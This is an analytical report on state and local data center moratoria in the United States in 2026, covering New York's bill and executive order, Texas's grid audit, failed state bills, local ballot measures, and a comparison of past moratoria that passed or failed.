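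The final text of New York's data center moratorium bill appeared late on June 1. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium Bill, Awaits Governor's Approval* explains that the bill exempted projects already under construction and changes to existing permits. On June 4 the Senate passed it 44 to 16 and the Assembly passed it 102 to 39.

Those margins were much larger than Maine's. Overriding a veto in New York takes two-thirds of all members, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members, and the bill passed with two more votes than that in each chamber. But legislators who vote for a bill don't always vote to override a governor of their own party, and a veto in late December would leave almost no time for an override vote before the legislature's term ended.

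Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat running for reelection, had said that towns should decide about data centers, but on July 14 she issued her own pause, Executive Order 62, without acting on the bill. The order was narrower than the bill in most respects.

| | Legislature's bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| What stops | New DEC permits | DEC review of incomplete applications |
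| Main exemptions | Projects under construction; changes to existing permits | Applications complete by July 14; sites mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care |
| Length | One year | Announced as up to one year |
| Lasting rules | Public hearings, disclosure of energy and water use, a separate utility rate class | None yet; agencies must study and propose them |

The order is stricter in one way, because it covers expansions of existing data centers. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) notes that the order doesn't affect local permits, so a developer can still seek a town's approval while the state application waits. The state's utility regulator must write a general environmental impact statement on data centers, which agencies will use to judge individual projects.

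Because the thresholds differ, a mid-sized project such as a 30-megawatt data center would have to wait under the bill but can go ahead under the order. Most of the projects that have drawn crowds to public meetings in New York are far larger and exceed both thresholds, including a 300-megawatt proposal in Tonawanda and a 635-megawatt one near Massena.

New York had four hyperscale data centers operating and applications pending for 39 more when Hochul signed the order, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. The state is still a small market. New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centers running at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 megawatts in Virginia.

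The bill remained unresolved for months. It was one of more than 750 that the legislature passed in 2026, and *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) listed it as still pending on September 2. On December 2 it still had not reached Governor Hochul's desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026), which covered a rally where supporters urged her to sign it. Hochul had also held the 2022 crypto mining bill until after an election.

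If the governor signed the bill, it would still extend the pause to smaller data centers and turn the hearing and disclosure requirements into law, so a later governor could not withdraw them alone. If the one-year pause runs from the date of signing, it would also last into late 2027.

The bill's environmental report could come out after the pause ends, as happened with the study for the crypto mining moratorium. The Rockefeller Institute says the report is due no sooner than 18 months after enactment, which is at least six months after permits resume, but the North Dakota memo says the DEC would have to prepare it before the pause lifts. If the Rockefeller Institute is right, legislators would again have to decide whether to extend the pause before seeing the report.

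### Texas stopped approvals without a bill

The Texas legislature had no regular session in 2026, so nobody could introduce a moratorium bill. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, imposed a de facto moratorium by telling the state's utility regulator and the grid operator ERCOT to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any of them could proceed.

Abbott said he was concerned about the grid's reliability. ERCOT had requests for more than 474 gigawatts of new power, over five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, and data centers accounted for about 90 percent of them, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Much of that demand will probably never appear, because developers often request connections for more sites than they intend to build. An audit can help a grid operator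 work out which projects are real.

The audit also covers issues that have little to do with reliability, including tax breaks, water use, noise and who owns each project. Residents and legislators in states with moratorium bills complained about the same issues. Projects that fail to meet the state's requirements will not get a connection.

Texas's pause should be short. ERCOT planned to file its audit report on December 10, according to Utility Dive (2026). Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that the first 300 projects, 90 percent of them data centers, could not proceed until mid-December. That put any new approvals after the November elections. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) tells developers not to treat the order as a ban.

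Hochul and Abbott belong to different parties and gave different reasons, but both could choose which projects to stop and for how long without needing legislators' votes. Both could also take credit for a pause while keeping the option to end it.

### Why committees let the other bills die

By mid-March, MultiState had counted 14 moratorium bills in 11 states, and none had passed its first chamber. Most never got a floor vote. Legislators don't have to explain why they let a bill die without a vote, so the main evidence of their reasons is what they passed instead.

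In South Dakota, SB 232 would have stopped new and expanded data centers of 50 megawatts or more until June 30, 2027. It and a similar House bill died without a floor vote. In March the state instead enacted SB 135, which makes data centers of 10 megawatts or more repay utilities for all the costs of serving them.

SB 135 also bars the state from limiting local governments' power to restrict or prohibit data centers. South Dakota's legislators therefore dealt with electricity bills themselves and let towns and counties decide whether to allow construction. A legislator could support this without opposing either the industry or the people living near proposed sites. Some legislators wanted more data centers, and the legislature considered a new incentive program the same year.

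Oklahoma also passed regulations instead of a pause. SB 1488 would have halted new data centers of 100 megawatts or more until November 2029 while the state studied their effects on water supplies and property values. The bill died, and in May the governor signed HB 2992, which requires utilities to set separate terms for customers using 75 megawatts or more, with contracts of at least ten years. Anyone buying land for such a project must also notify the county and adjoining landowners within 60 days.

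Virginia had much more to lose from a pause, and HB 1515 would have covered projects as small as 1 megawatt. The bill failed, but by mid-June the state had turned 15 other data center bills into nine laws. One directs regulators to make sure households don't subsidize users of 25 megawatts or more. Others deal with noise, water, emissions from backup generators and forecasts of electricity demand.

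These cases only partly fit the pattern from fracking. Virginia had an established industry to protect, as Pennsylvania did with its gas wells, but South Dakota and Oklahoma had much smaller ones and still refused a pause. In all three data center cases, legislators could vote for a milder bill instead and describe it as solving the problem that worried most constituents. The moratoria might have failed even without the milder bills.

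Milder bills could also fail, as Vermont's H.727 did. It passed the state Senate 26 to 3 and the House on a nearly unanimous voice vote, but Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed it, arguing that existing rules already dealt with the concerns. The House then voted 83 to 52 to override, seven votes short of two-thirds, so support was softer than the voice vote had suggested. Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727* reports that all 52 Republicans present backed the governor and that many members were absent.

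### The arguments over a pause

Building unions objected mainly to losing work. Mark McManus, president of the national plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said a moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs." Ed Nadeau, who leads the union's New York association, worried about construction jobs during the 12-month freeze but opposed nothing else in New York's bill, according to News From The States. His members had trained for years to build and maintain data centers.

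Nadeau's position helps explain why rules on costs and disclosure passed more easily than pauses. A union can accept a rule that makes a data center more expensive, as long as somebody still builds it. During a pause, the union's members lose work immediately, while the benefits of better planning come later and go to other people.

Business groups opposed more of the New York bill. The state's Business Council called its requirements "expansive and unworkable" and predicted serious economic harm. Industry representatives also worried that even a one-year halt would lead developers to think they were unwelcome. This objection has some merit, because a company choosing a site for a building it will use for decades may care more about a state's future policy than about a one-year delay. But it is hard to test, because nobody can count the projects that companies never proposed.

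In Maine, Republican Billy Bob Faulkingham argued that data centers were important to national security and that the country's enemies would keep building them. Arguments about AI itself were otherwise rare. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard 2026) found that opposition to AI as a product motivates some local activists but is almost entirely absent from state bills.

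Supporters of a pause talked most about electricity bills. A utility that connects a large data center may need new power lines, substations or generating plants, and it normally recovers the cost from its customers over decades. If it spent $200 million and spread the cost over a million households, each would pay $200, plus financing costs, for equipment it doesn't need. If the data center closes early or never opens, the other customers have to pay the whole cost.

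Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* supported New York's bill by warning about fossil-fuel infrastructure for "proposed facilities that may never materialize." Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies, said that states were often paying to attract the same projects. It called the projects "huge, fast-moving, and highly subsidized" in a statement quoted in OK Energy Today's *Oklahoma is among 12 states considering data center bans* (2026).

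Concern about electricity bills is a more direct argument for new rules on who pays than for a pause. A state that can write those rules quickly does not need to stop construction first. The case for pausing is that utilities may sign contracts for expensive equipment before the rules are ready, and legislators cannot easily undo those contracts. Sachs argued in Maine that other states had let development outpace policy and were now struggling to limit the damage.

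Environmental groups agreed on the risks but not on how long a pause should last. Food & Water Watch originally proposed a three-year pause in New York and wanted Hochul to extend her order. The Environmental Defense Fund treated the order as a first step toward statewide standards. Without such standards, projects blocked in one town could move to another. The New York Public Interest Research Group preferred the legislature's bill and saw the order as a compromise between the tech industry and the public.

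Governors mostly accepted that data centers caused problems but disagreed with legislators about the remedy. None of the three governors here defended unrestricted construction, but Mills of Maine wanted an exemption, Hochul of New York wanted a higher threshold, and Scott of Vermont wanted no new law.

### What legislatures enacted instead

Bernard counted 47 data center measures that states had adopted in their 2026 legislative sessions by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine cut existing incentives and twelve required studies or data collection. About 11 percent of the bills introduced offered new or larger incentives, down from 32 percent of the bills he had reviewed a year earlier.

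Cost-allocation laws were the most common alternative to a pause. They usually put large data centers in their own rate class, so that a utility can charge them for the equipment they require. The details vary considerably:

| State | Applies from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 10 MW | Data center repays all costs, including those left behind if it closes |
| Oklahoma | 75 MW | Separate rates and contracts of at least ten years |
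| Alabama | 150 MW | Contract must cover added costs and benefit other customers |
| Tennessee | No minimum given | Data center pays the full cost of new infrastructure |
| Florida | Large-scale facilities | Utilities may not shift costs to households or small businesses |

These laws deal with the cost of equipment better than with the price of electricity. If data centers increase demand across a regional market, the price can rise for everyone, even when each data center pays for its own power lines. Regulators also have to decide which costs a data center caused, and utilities know more about that than regulators do.

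At least 38 states offer tax breaks for data centers, most often an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment. These breaks cost some states more than $1 billion a year, according to McWard. Cutting them saves money without stopping anyone from building, and several states did so in 2026. Washington removed certain exemptions, and Oregon barred new data centers from one of its property tax exemptions. Maine excluded future data centers from its business incentives the same spring its moratorium failed.

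Some states paused tax incentives for data centers. Arizona used the word "moratorium" for a three-year suspension of data center tax credits in its budget. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker declared a two-year pause on his state's incentives from July 1, and Ohio Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, told officials to stop taking new tax exemption requests while legislators studied the subject. Construction may continue during these pauses, so headlines about them can mislead anyone counting moratoria.

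The substitutes probably won't slow construction much. Bernard points out that the largest technology companies have a lot of money and are desperate for more computing power. A company willing to spend billions on chips can usually afford a substation, though losing a tax break could persuade it to choose another state.

### Bills planned for 2027

Legislators in several states plan to try again. In New Mexico, Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, a Democrat, and several colleagues intend to introduce a statewide moratorium in the 2027 session. *Data center moratorium may come up in the next legislative session* (Salas, 2026) attributes the plan to concerns about Project Jupiter, a large data center under construction in the state.

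Virginia's next attempt at a pause is more ambitious than its last. Russet Perry, a Democratic state senator, has proposed a three-year halt from July 2027 that would cover local approvals, state permits and related energy projects (Krishnan, 2026, *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*). The state would use the time to plan for the effects on the grid and on customers' bills (Potomac Local News, 2026, *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill*). Loudoun County concluded that it had no power to adopt a blanket pause like the one in her bill.

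Two competing data center bills died in Colorado in 2026, and legislators are now drafting both a moratorium on hyperscale facilities and possible tax incentives, according to Focal News' *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026). The incoming governor, Phil Weiser, has promised to sign regulation, but that doesn't commit him to signing a pause.

Maine's legislators will take up data centers again under a new governor, since Mills leaves office in January. In November, two supporters of LD 307, Nicole Grohoski and Sophie Warren, announced a plan to regulate data centers (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). Meanwhile, voters or officials in several Maine towns have adopted their own restrictions.

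## Why do towns and voters approve pauses more readily than legislatures?

Most of the statewide bills of 2026 failed in committee. By early October, however, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). In November, voters took the more restrictive side in 40 of 41 local contests.

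A town council can act with a single vote, its members live near the site, and developers struggle to lobby hundreds of councils at once. But most of the ballot contests took place where opponents were already well organized, so the results probably overstate an average town's support for a pause.

### What the April 2026 survey found

Bommarito compiled the most detailed list of local pauses. He used AI research agents to collect about 4,400 ordinances, resolutions, meeting minutes and other documents from all 50 states. A language model sorted them and extracted terms such as each pause's length and exemptions. He then reviewed the extracted records by hand.

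Bommarito counts 222 legal measures, including proposals, from more than 180 local jurisdictions and a few states. His project website lists 148 as in force, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50 as replaced, expired or rescinded, so at most 198 had taken effect.

About 207 of the 222 moratoria cover data centers. Roughly 40 cover crypto mining, 16 battery storage, eight solar farms and three wind turbines, and some cover more than one of these. Ohio had the most with 35, followed by Michigan with 34 and Georgia with 24. Of the 213 with a known date, 59 came in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. They usually last six months or a year.

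Bommarito identifies four triggers for a moratorium. The most common is a gap in the rules, because many zoning codes don't cover a building that uses 100 megawatts. About 40 percent of the 348 texts he analyzed cite such a gap. The other triggers are a sudden rush of proposals, a change in federal policy and a safety incident.

The main safety incident was a fire on January 16, 2025, at the 300-megawatt Moss Landing battery storage plant in Monterey County, California. It released toxic smoke, forced nearby residents to evacuate and took days to control. Monterey County, Orange County and at least three California cities paused new battery projects in the following weeks and months. Bommarito also attributes a wave of battery pauses in New York to the fire, but he reports that some Long Island towns had begun adopting them in late 2024, so local incidents must explain part of that wave.

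His method misses small rural townships that keep their records on paper. It also undercounts battery, solar and wind pauses, because he began by searching for data centers. More seriously, the list can't be used to estimate how often local proposals pass, because he did not set out to count proposals that councils rejected and removed one that had slipped in.

### The count since April

Later totals are much higher, though they come from different methods. At the end of June, Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 bans and moratoria since 2023. KGTV reported nearly 500 in October, while *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, from Tom's Hardware, used the figure of more than 300. Ohio alone had 125 local moratoria by the November election (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center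 moratoriums*).

Some places now act before a developer arrives (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10 with no applications pending, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

Five hundred is still a small share of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. A little over 1 percent of them had acted, compared with two of the 50 states, or 4 percent. The comparison is unfair to the towns, since most have never had a data center proposal, but it shows how much the apparent local success depends on the number of places that could try.

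Councils sometimes reject a proposed pause. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5.

### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorted them by what they would do:

| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
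|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Ban large ones, or ban with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Pause data centers for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Require a public vote on certain large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Apply zoning rules to unzoned land | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
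| Advise officials against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advise officials in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Allow data centers on particular land, or uphold terms for a project | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Rejected |
| Add reviews for large industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

Only three of the measures were temporary moratoria. Seventeen were full or partial bans. These were stricter than most of the pauses that state legislatures refused, but each covered only one community. Nine were advisory and changed no law. Ohio held 21 of the contests, more than half, and four of those concerned rezoning in one city, Wilmington.

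Most of the reported margins were large. In the Ohio village of Perry, more than 87 percent of voters approved the financial guarantees, and Trenton's ban passed 80 percent to 20. About 80 percent of Wilmington's voters rejected each rezoning. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters across all the measures opposed data center development.

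Supporters of restriction won 27 ballot contests in which they needed a "yes" vote and 13 in which they needed a "no." Voters' tendency to vote no when they are unsure about a measure therefore can't explain these results.

### Two towns that went the other way

The exception on November 3 was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for large projects by 325 to 105. The measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a project. It would not have affected a multibillion-dollar data center already planned there, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The mayor, who opposed the measure, disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers.

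The measure's supporters said a campaign against it played a major role in its defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). If they are right, organized opposition can defeat such a measure in a small town, and the absence of that opposition elsewhere may have helped the other measures pass.

A second town, Clarksville, Arkansas, sided with a developer on December 1, when voters allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The vote covered the financing and did not directly decide whether the project would go ahead, according to McCauley (2026), *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. With Clarksville's two measures added to McCauley's count, voters had chosen restriction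 in 46 of 49 votes in 2026. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban a week later.

Both towns already had a project under way or approved, which is similar to the pattern with fracking. But voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected the terms for a data center campus that was already under construction, so an existing project doesn't guarantee local support.

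### Which places get to vote

Measures reach the ballot mostly where opposition is already strong. More than half of November's measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mahoney, and organizers have little reason to collect signatures where most residents support the data center. In Trenton, a residents' group formed after two projects and gathered the signatures for the ban (Costello and Nissley, 2026, *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*). According to Krawczyk's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, the year's first data center vote, in a Wisconsin city, was also a response to unwanted construction.

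The 98 percent success rate for data center restrictions on November 3 is closer to the rate for towns where residents were angry enough to force a vote than to the rate for all American towns. Selection alone doesn't explain such a lopsided result well, because campaigners also chose where to propose the nuclear initiatives of 1976 and lost every time.

Polls avoid this problem because they also include people in places with no measure on the ballot. A Gallup poll published in May found that about 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their local area, Rogelberg reported. Someone can oppose a data center nearby and still want the state to allow data centers elsewhere.

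In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, a measure closer to a state moratorium (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Yet Ohio was not among the 16 states where legislators introduced a statewide moratorium in the 2025–26 sessions. Lack of public support therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between towns and legislatures, at least in Ohio.

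That support might shrink during a well-funded campaign about jobs and taxes, as support for California's Proposition 15 may have done in 1976.

### Why a pause is easier to pass locally

People who live near a data center face burdens that other residents of the state don't. Bommarito puts the noise from cooling equipment and generators at 75 to 85 decibels, day and night. A single campus can cover hundreds of acres. Its construction workers may commute from other counties, and its customers can be anywhere. Most state legislators represent districts with no proposed site, so they have less reason to oppose the industry over a data center.

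Fracking had roughly the opposite politics. The largest gains went to a few counties, so a statewide majority could support a ban without losing much. The most widely shared cost of data centers is higher electricity bills. Legislatures responded with rules on who pays, and many let local governments decide where data centers could go.

Some of the gains from a data center stay local, especially property tax. Officials in Jay, Maine, wanted an exemption from the state's moratorium because of these gains, which may also have helped the project in Clarksville. Local voters can favor a data center when it brings enough money or replaces a lost employer.

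Procedure also favors towns. A council usually needs one majority vote, while a state bill can be blocked at several stages. A council can also try again within weeks, as Memphis did, whereas a failed state bill may have to wait until the next session. Some states require more than a simple majority of the council. California, for example, requires four-fifths for an emergency moratorium.

Lobbying is harder for the industry at the local level. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes how complex it is to lobby hundreds of local governments that are each considering different rules. In a state capital, developers, business groups and building unions can concentrate on a few committee chairs and the governor. This explanation is plausible, but it has less evidence behind it than the others, because nobody has published a comparison of what the industry spends on opposing local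 and state pauses.

Local officials may also have more to fear from their voters than state legislators, who are much harder to blame when they quietly let a bill die in committee. In Piqua, Ohio, residents voted two to one to ban data centers and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta project a year earlier, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

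Some towns acted because their state had not. Boise's mayor, Lauren McLean, said she was "pulling the emergency brake" because there was no statewide moratorium. In California, cities and counties passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, pauses or bans between June and October as state rules lagged, according to LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026). MultiState linked the growing use of ballot measures to the veto of Maine's bill. A failed state bill can therefore lead to several local successes, which widens the gap between the local and state records.

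### Ohio's attempt at a statewide vote

A statewide vote is harder to organize than a local one. In Ohio, Conserve Ohio's proposed ban on data centers above 25 megawatts did not reach the 2026 ballot because the group collected too few signatures.

The group had little time to gather signatures. The petition was certified on March 16, 2026, but still needed the Ohio Ballot Board's approval before the group could start collecting them, according to OSU Farm Office, an Ohio State University site for farmers. The signatures were due by July 1 and had to come from at least half of the state's counties.

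The group needed exactly 413,487 valid signatures, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026). Even if it had started on the day of the March certification, it would have needed almost 3,900 a day. In Clarksville, by comparison, residents forced a vote on each bond measure with 425 signatures. The association acknowledged the public's frustration but opposed closing Ohio to large technology investments.

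Few campaigners elsewhere tried to hold a statewide vote. By August, Ballotpedia News (2026) had found only two statewide ballot measures on data centers that had been introduced, compared with eight local measures that had been certified and another 17 potential ones.

In November, nine Ohio communities passed measures modeled on Conserve Ohio's proposal, according to The Highland County Press. The group has also urged Ohioans to press legislators for a 12-month statewide moratorium before the end of 2026.

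## Which events and coalitions separated success from failure?

Towns approve data center pauses far more readily than states do, but some statewide proposals have succeeded. The first table below compares 12 state moratoria that took effect with 11 proposals that failed. It leaves out ballot measures, which bypass legislators and governors, and New York's data center bill, which Governor Hochul had not acted on by early December 2026.

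### Rules for classifying the cases

An accident counts if supporters cited it, and a project counts if a particular site featured heavily in the debate. An industry is "established" if the state already had enough of its facilities for owners, workers or towns to depend on the income. Building unions count as opposed only if a construction union or building trades group publicly stated its opposition.

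A proposal counts as bipartisan if more than a handful of legislators from each party backed it, or if each party held a chamber or governorship that approved it. For a governor's order, the entry reflects the bill the order replaced. A governor counts as opposed if the governor vetoed the proposal or publicly resisted it.

The "study or test" column covers proposals that called for a study or new rules, or that made permits depend on a technical finding. A concession is an exemption for someone with a stake in the outcome, or something else that opponents wanted. A minimum size doesn't count as a concession, because most data center bills had one. A question mark means the answer is unclear.

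| Proposal | Outcome | Accident or project | Industry | Building unions | Both parties | Governor | Study or test | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California nuclear law, 1976 | Passed | Neither | Established | ? | ? | Not opposed | Yes | Yes |
| Minnesota nuclear ban, 1994 | Passed | Project | Established | ? | Yes | Not opposed | No | Yes |
| North Carolina hog farms, 1997 | Passed | Accident | Established | ? | Yes | Not opposed | Yes | Yes |
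| Wisconsin sulfide mines, 1998 | Passed | Project | Little | ? | Yes | Not opposed | Yes | No |
| New York fracking order, 2010 | Passed | Accident | Little | ? | Yes | Not opposed | Yes | Yes |
| Connecticut wind farms, 2011 | Passed | Project | Little | ? | ? | Not opposed | Yes | No |
| New Jersey one-year fracking pause, 2012 | Passed | Neither | Little | ? | Yes | Not opposed | Yes | No |
| Maryland fracking ban, 2017 | Passed | Neither | Little | ? | Yes | Not opposed | No | No |
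| North Carolina wind farms, July 2017 | Passed | Neither | Little | ? | Yes | Opposed | Yes | Yes |
| New York crypto mines, 2022 | Passed | Project | Established | Opposed | No | Not opposed | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois carbon dioxide pipelines, 2024 | Passed | Both | Little | ? | ? | Not opposed | Yes | Yes |
| New York data center order, 2026 | Passed | Project | Little | Opposed | ? | Not opposed | Yes | Yes |
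| New York fracking bill, 2010 | Failed | Accident | Little | ? | Yes | Opposed | Yes | No |
| New Jersey permanent fracking ban, 2011 | Failed | Neither | Little | ? | Yes | Opposed | No | No |
| Pennsylvania fracking bills, 2010s | Failed | Accident | Established | ? | ? | Opposed | ? | ? |
| North Carolina wind bill, March 2017 | Failed | Neither | Little | ? | No | ? | Yes | No |
| Florida fracking ban, 2019 | Failed | ? | Little | ? | Yes | Not opposed | No | ? |
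| California oil and gas bill, 2021 | Failed | Neither | Established | Opposed | No | ? | No | No |
| New York crypto bill, 2021 | Failed | Project | Established | Opposed | No | ? | Yes | No |
| Maine data center bill, 2026 | Failed | Project | Little | Opposed | No | Opposed | Yes | No |
| Virginia data center bill, 2026 | Failed | ? | Established | ? | ? | ? | No | ? |
| South Dakota data center bill, 2026 | Failed | ? | Little | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
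| Oklahoma data center bill, 2026 | Failed | ? | Little | ? | ? | ? | Yes | ? |

Some entries in the table are judgment calls. The table lists New York as having "little" industry because only four of its data centers were hyperscale when Hochul signed her order. But NOTUS reported that the state has at least 133 data centers in total, compared with about 637 in Virginia and 504 in Texas.

### The factors that differed

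The totals below leave out the question marks.

| Factor | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Recent accident or disputed project | 8 of 12 | 4 of 7 |
| Little or no industry in the state | 8 of 12 | 7 of 11 |
| Building unions opposed | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Support from both parties | 7 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Governor not opposed | 11 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| Study or technical test | 10 of 12 | 5 of 9 |
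| Concession | 8 of 12 | 0 of 6 |

Concessions separate the successes from the failures most clearly. Supporters offered them in eight of the 12 successes and in none of the six failures for which this is known.

Legislators who don't support a bill may also reject a concession, as some did in Maine. The House voted 115 to 29 against the exemption for the data center in Jay, as Bangor Daily News (2026) reported. Only 79 members voted for the bill itself, so at least 36 of those who rejected the exemption did not vote for the moratorium. Some of them may have wanted to keep the bill easy to veto.

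A concession also has to address what opponents would lose. Hochul's order promised wage standards and local hiring on future data centers, but the plumbers' and pipefitters' union still objected to the pause, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

The governor's position also differs sharply between successes and failures, but this is partly by definition, because a veto usually ends a bill. North Carolina's wind moratorium is the only success with an opposed governor, Roy Cooper, who signed it reluctantly.

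Successful moratoria had support from both parties more often than failed ones did. Three of the failures also had bipartisan support, but in two of these, in New York and New Jersey, the legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it. Bipartisan support therefore seems to help a bill pass the legislature more than it protects the bill from a veto.

Accidents and disputed projects barely distinguish the moratoria that passed from those that failed. A disputed project can also work against a moratorium when the host town wants the project built, as happened in Jay.

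Calls for a study were common among both the successes and the failures. A study lets legislators vote for a delay without first deciding that a technology is dangerous. Outright bans are harder to justify, and three of the four failures without a study or test were attempts to end a practice permanently. Maryland did ban fracking, after spending years studying the risks.

The table offers little evidence about unions, because their position is clear in only five of the 23 cases. They opposed the moratorium in all five, and two of those passed. AP's *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor* (2026) lists unions among the opponents of the data center bills, along with developers, chambers of commerce, technology companies and electric utilities, which makes it hard to isolate the unions' effect.

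Unions can also influence politicians who would otherwise support a pause. The Bangor Daily News noted that Graham Platner, who was running against Governor Mills for a US Senate nomination, did not criticize her veto. Maine Building Trades, which opposed the moratorium, had been instrumental in his political rise.

The successes and failures did not differ in the size of the industry. This seems to conflict with the fracking cases, where no state with a working industry passed a halt through its legislature. But all four successes with an established industry included a concession, and all four without a concession came where there was little industry. So a moratorium may need either few people who stand to lose from it or terms that protect those who do.

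### Necessary conditions and causes

A comparison like this is better at ruling out necessary conditions than at finding causes. No factor in the table is present in all 12 successes. Maryland banned fracking without a preceding accident or dispute over a project, North Carolina passed a moratorium on hog farms even though the industry was not small, and New York passed its crypto law without bipartisan support.

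All 12 successes had either little industry or a concession, but this could be a coincidence. Four had an established industry and four had no concession. If these two traits were unrelated, there would be about a 14 percent chance that no success had both. Seven factors form 21 pairs, so at least one pair could easily produce a pattern like this by chance.

The combination does not guarantee success, because seven failed proposals also came from states with little industry. Someone who knows which proposals passed may also be quicker to notice concessions in those proposals.

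The gaps in the table make this problem worse. Reporters write about a bill's exemptions and the governor's opinion once the bill has a chance of passing. South Dakota's bill died early and has six question marks, while no success has more than two. If several of the bills that got little coverage also contained generous exemptions, concessions would look much less important.

Four pairs of proposals give somewhat better evidence. New York's fracking bill, New Jersey's fracking ban, North Carolina's wind bill and New York's first crypto bill all failed, but a related measure passed in the same state within about a year and a half. Each state's industry was roughly the same both times, while the proposal changed the most. Three of the later versions included a concession, and New Jersey's was temporary.

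These pairs still can't prove that the changes were decisive. Between New York's two crypto votes, for example, the sponsor had another year to build support, and the state got a new governor. The pairs also leave out states where supporters narrowed a bill and lost again.

### Governors who substitute a narrower pause

Three governors responded to a broad bill by offering something narrower or shorter.

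| | Paterson, New York, 2010 | Christie, New Jersey, 2011 | Hochul, New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature's bill | Halt on all fracking until May 2011 | Permanent fracking ban | One-year halt on data centers of 20 MW or more |
| Governor's substitute | Halt on high-volume fracking in horizontal wells until at least July 2011 | One-year fracking moratorium | Halt on data centers of 50 MW or more, announced as up to a year |
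| What happened to the bill | Vetoed | Legislators accepted the changes | Unsigned by December 2 |
| Prospects for an override | Assembly vote was seven short | Poor, without Republican votes | Vote on passage was large enough |

A veto gives governors a strong bargaining position because legislators who can't override it must choose between the governor's version and nothing. In New Jersey, Senator Bob Gordon, who sponsored the fracking ban, wanted to try to override Governor Chris Christie's veto. But Republican legislators had never given Democrats enough votes to override one of Christie's vetoes, according to WHYY's *Christie conditionally vetoes no-frack bill, calls for water quality study*.

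Legislative leaders did not schedule an override vote. Sierra Club's *Legislature Fails to Protect Our Water from Fracking* (2012) criticized legislators for agreeing instead to a "weak one year moratorium." Republicans had been willing to vote for the ban, but probably not to override their own governor's veto.

An executive order puts legislators in an even weaker position, because it takes effect without their consent. A legislator might vote to override the governor's veto if the alternative were no pause at all. But once the governor has stopped the largest projects by order, an override would add only the restrictions in the bill that go beyond the order, and those may not be worth a fight with the leader of the legislator's own party.

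Hochul's order made the bill less urgent but did not end the campaign for it. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, one of the bill's main sponsors, appeared with Hochul at the signing. WAMC reported that Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie said Hochul was not looking to veto the bill and wanted to keep discussing it. Two weeks later, *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules* (French, 2026) described legislators as still wanting a role. In December, Gonzalez spoke at the pro-bill rally that Dalban covered.

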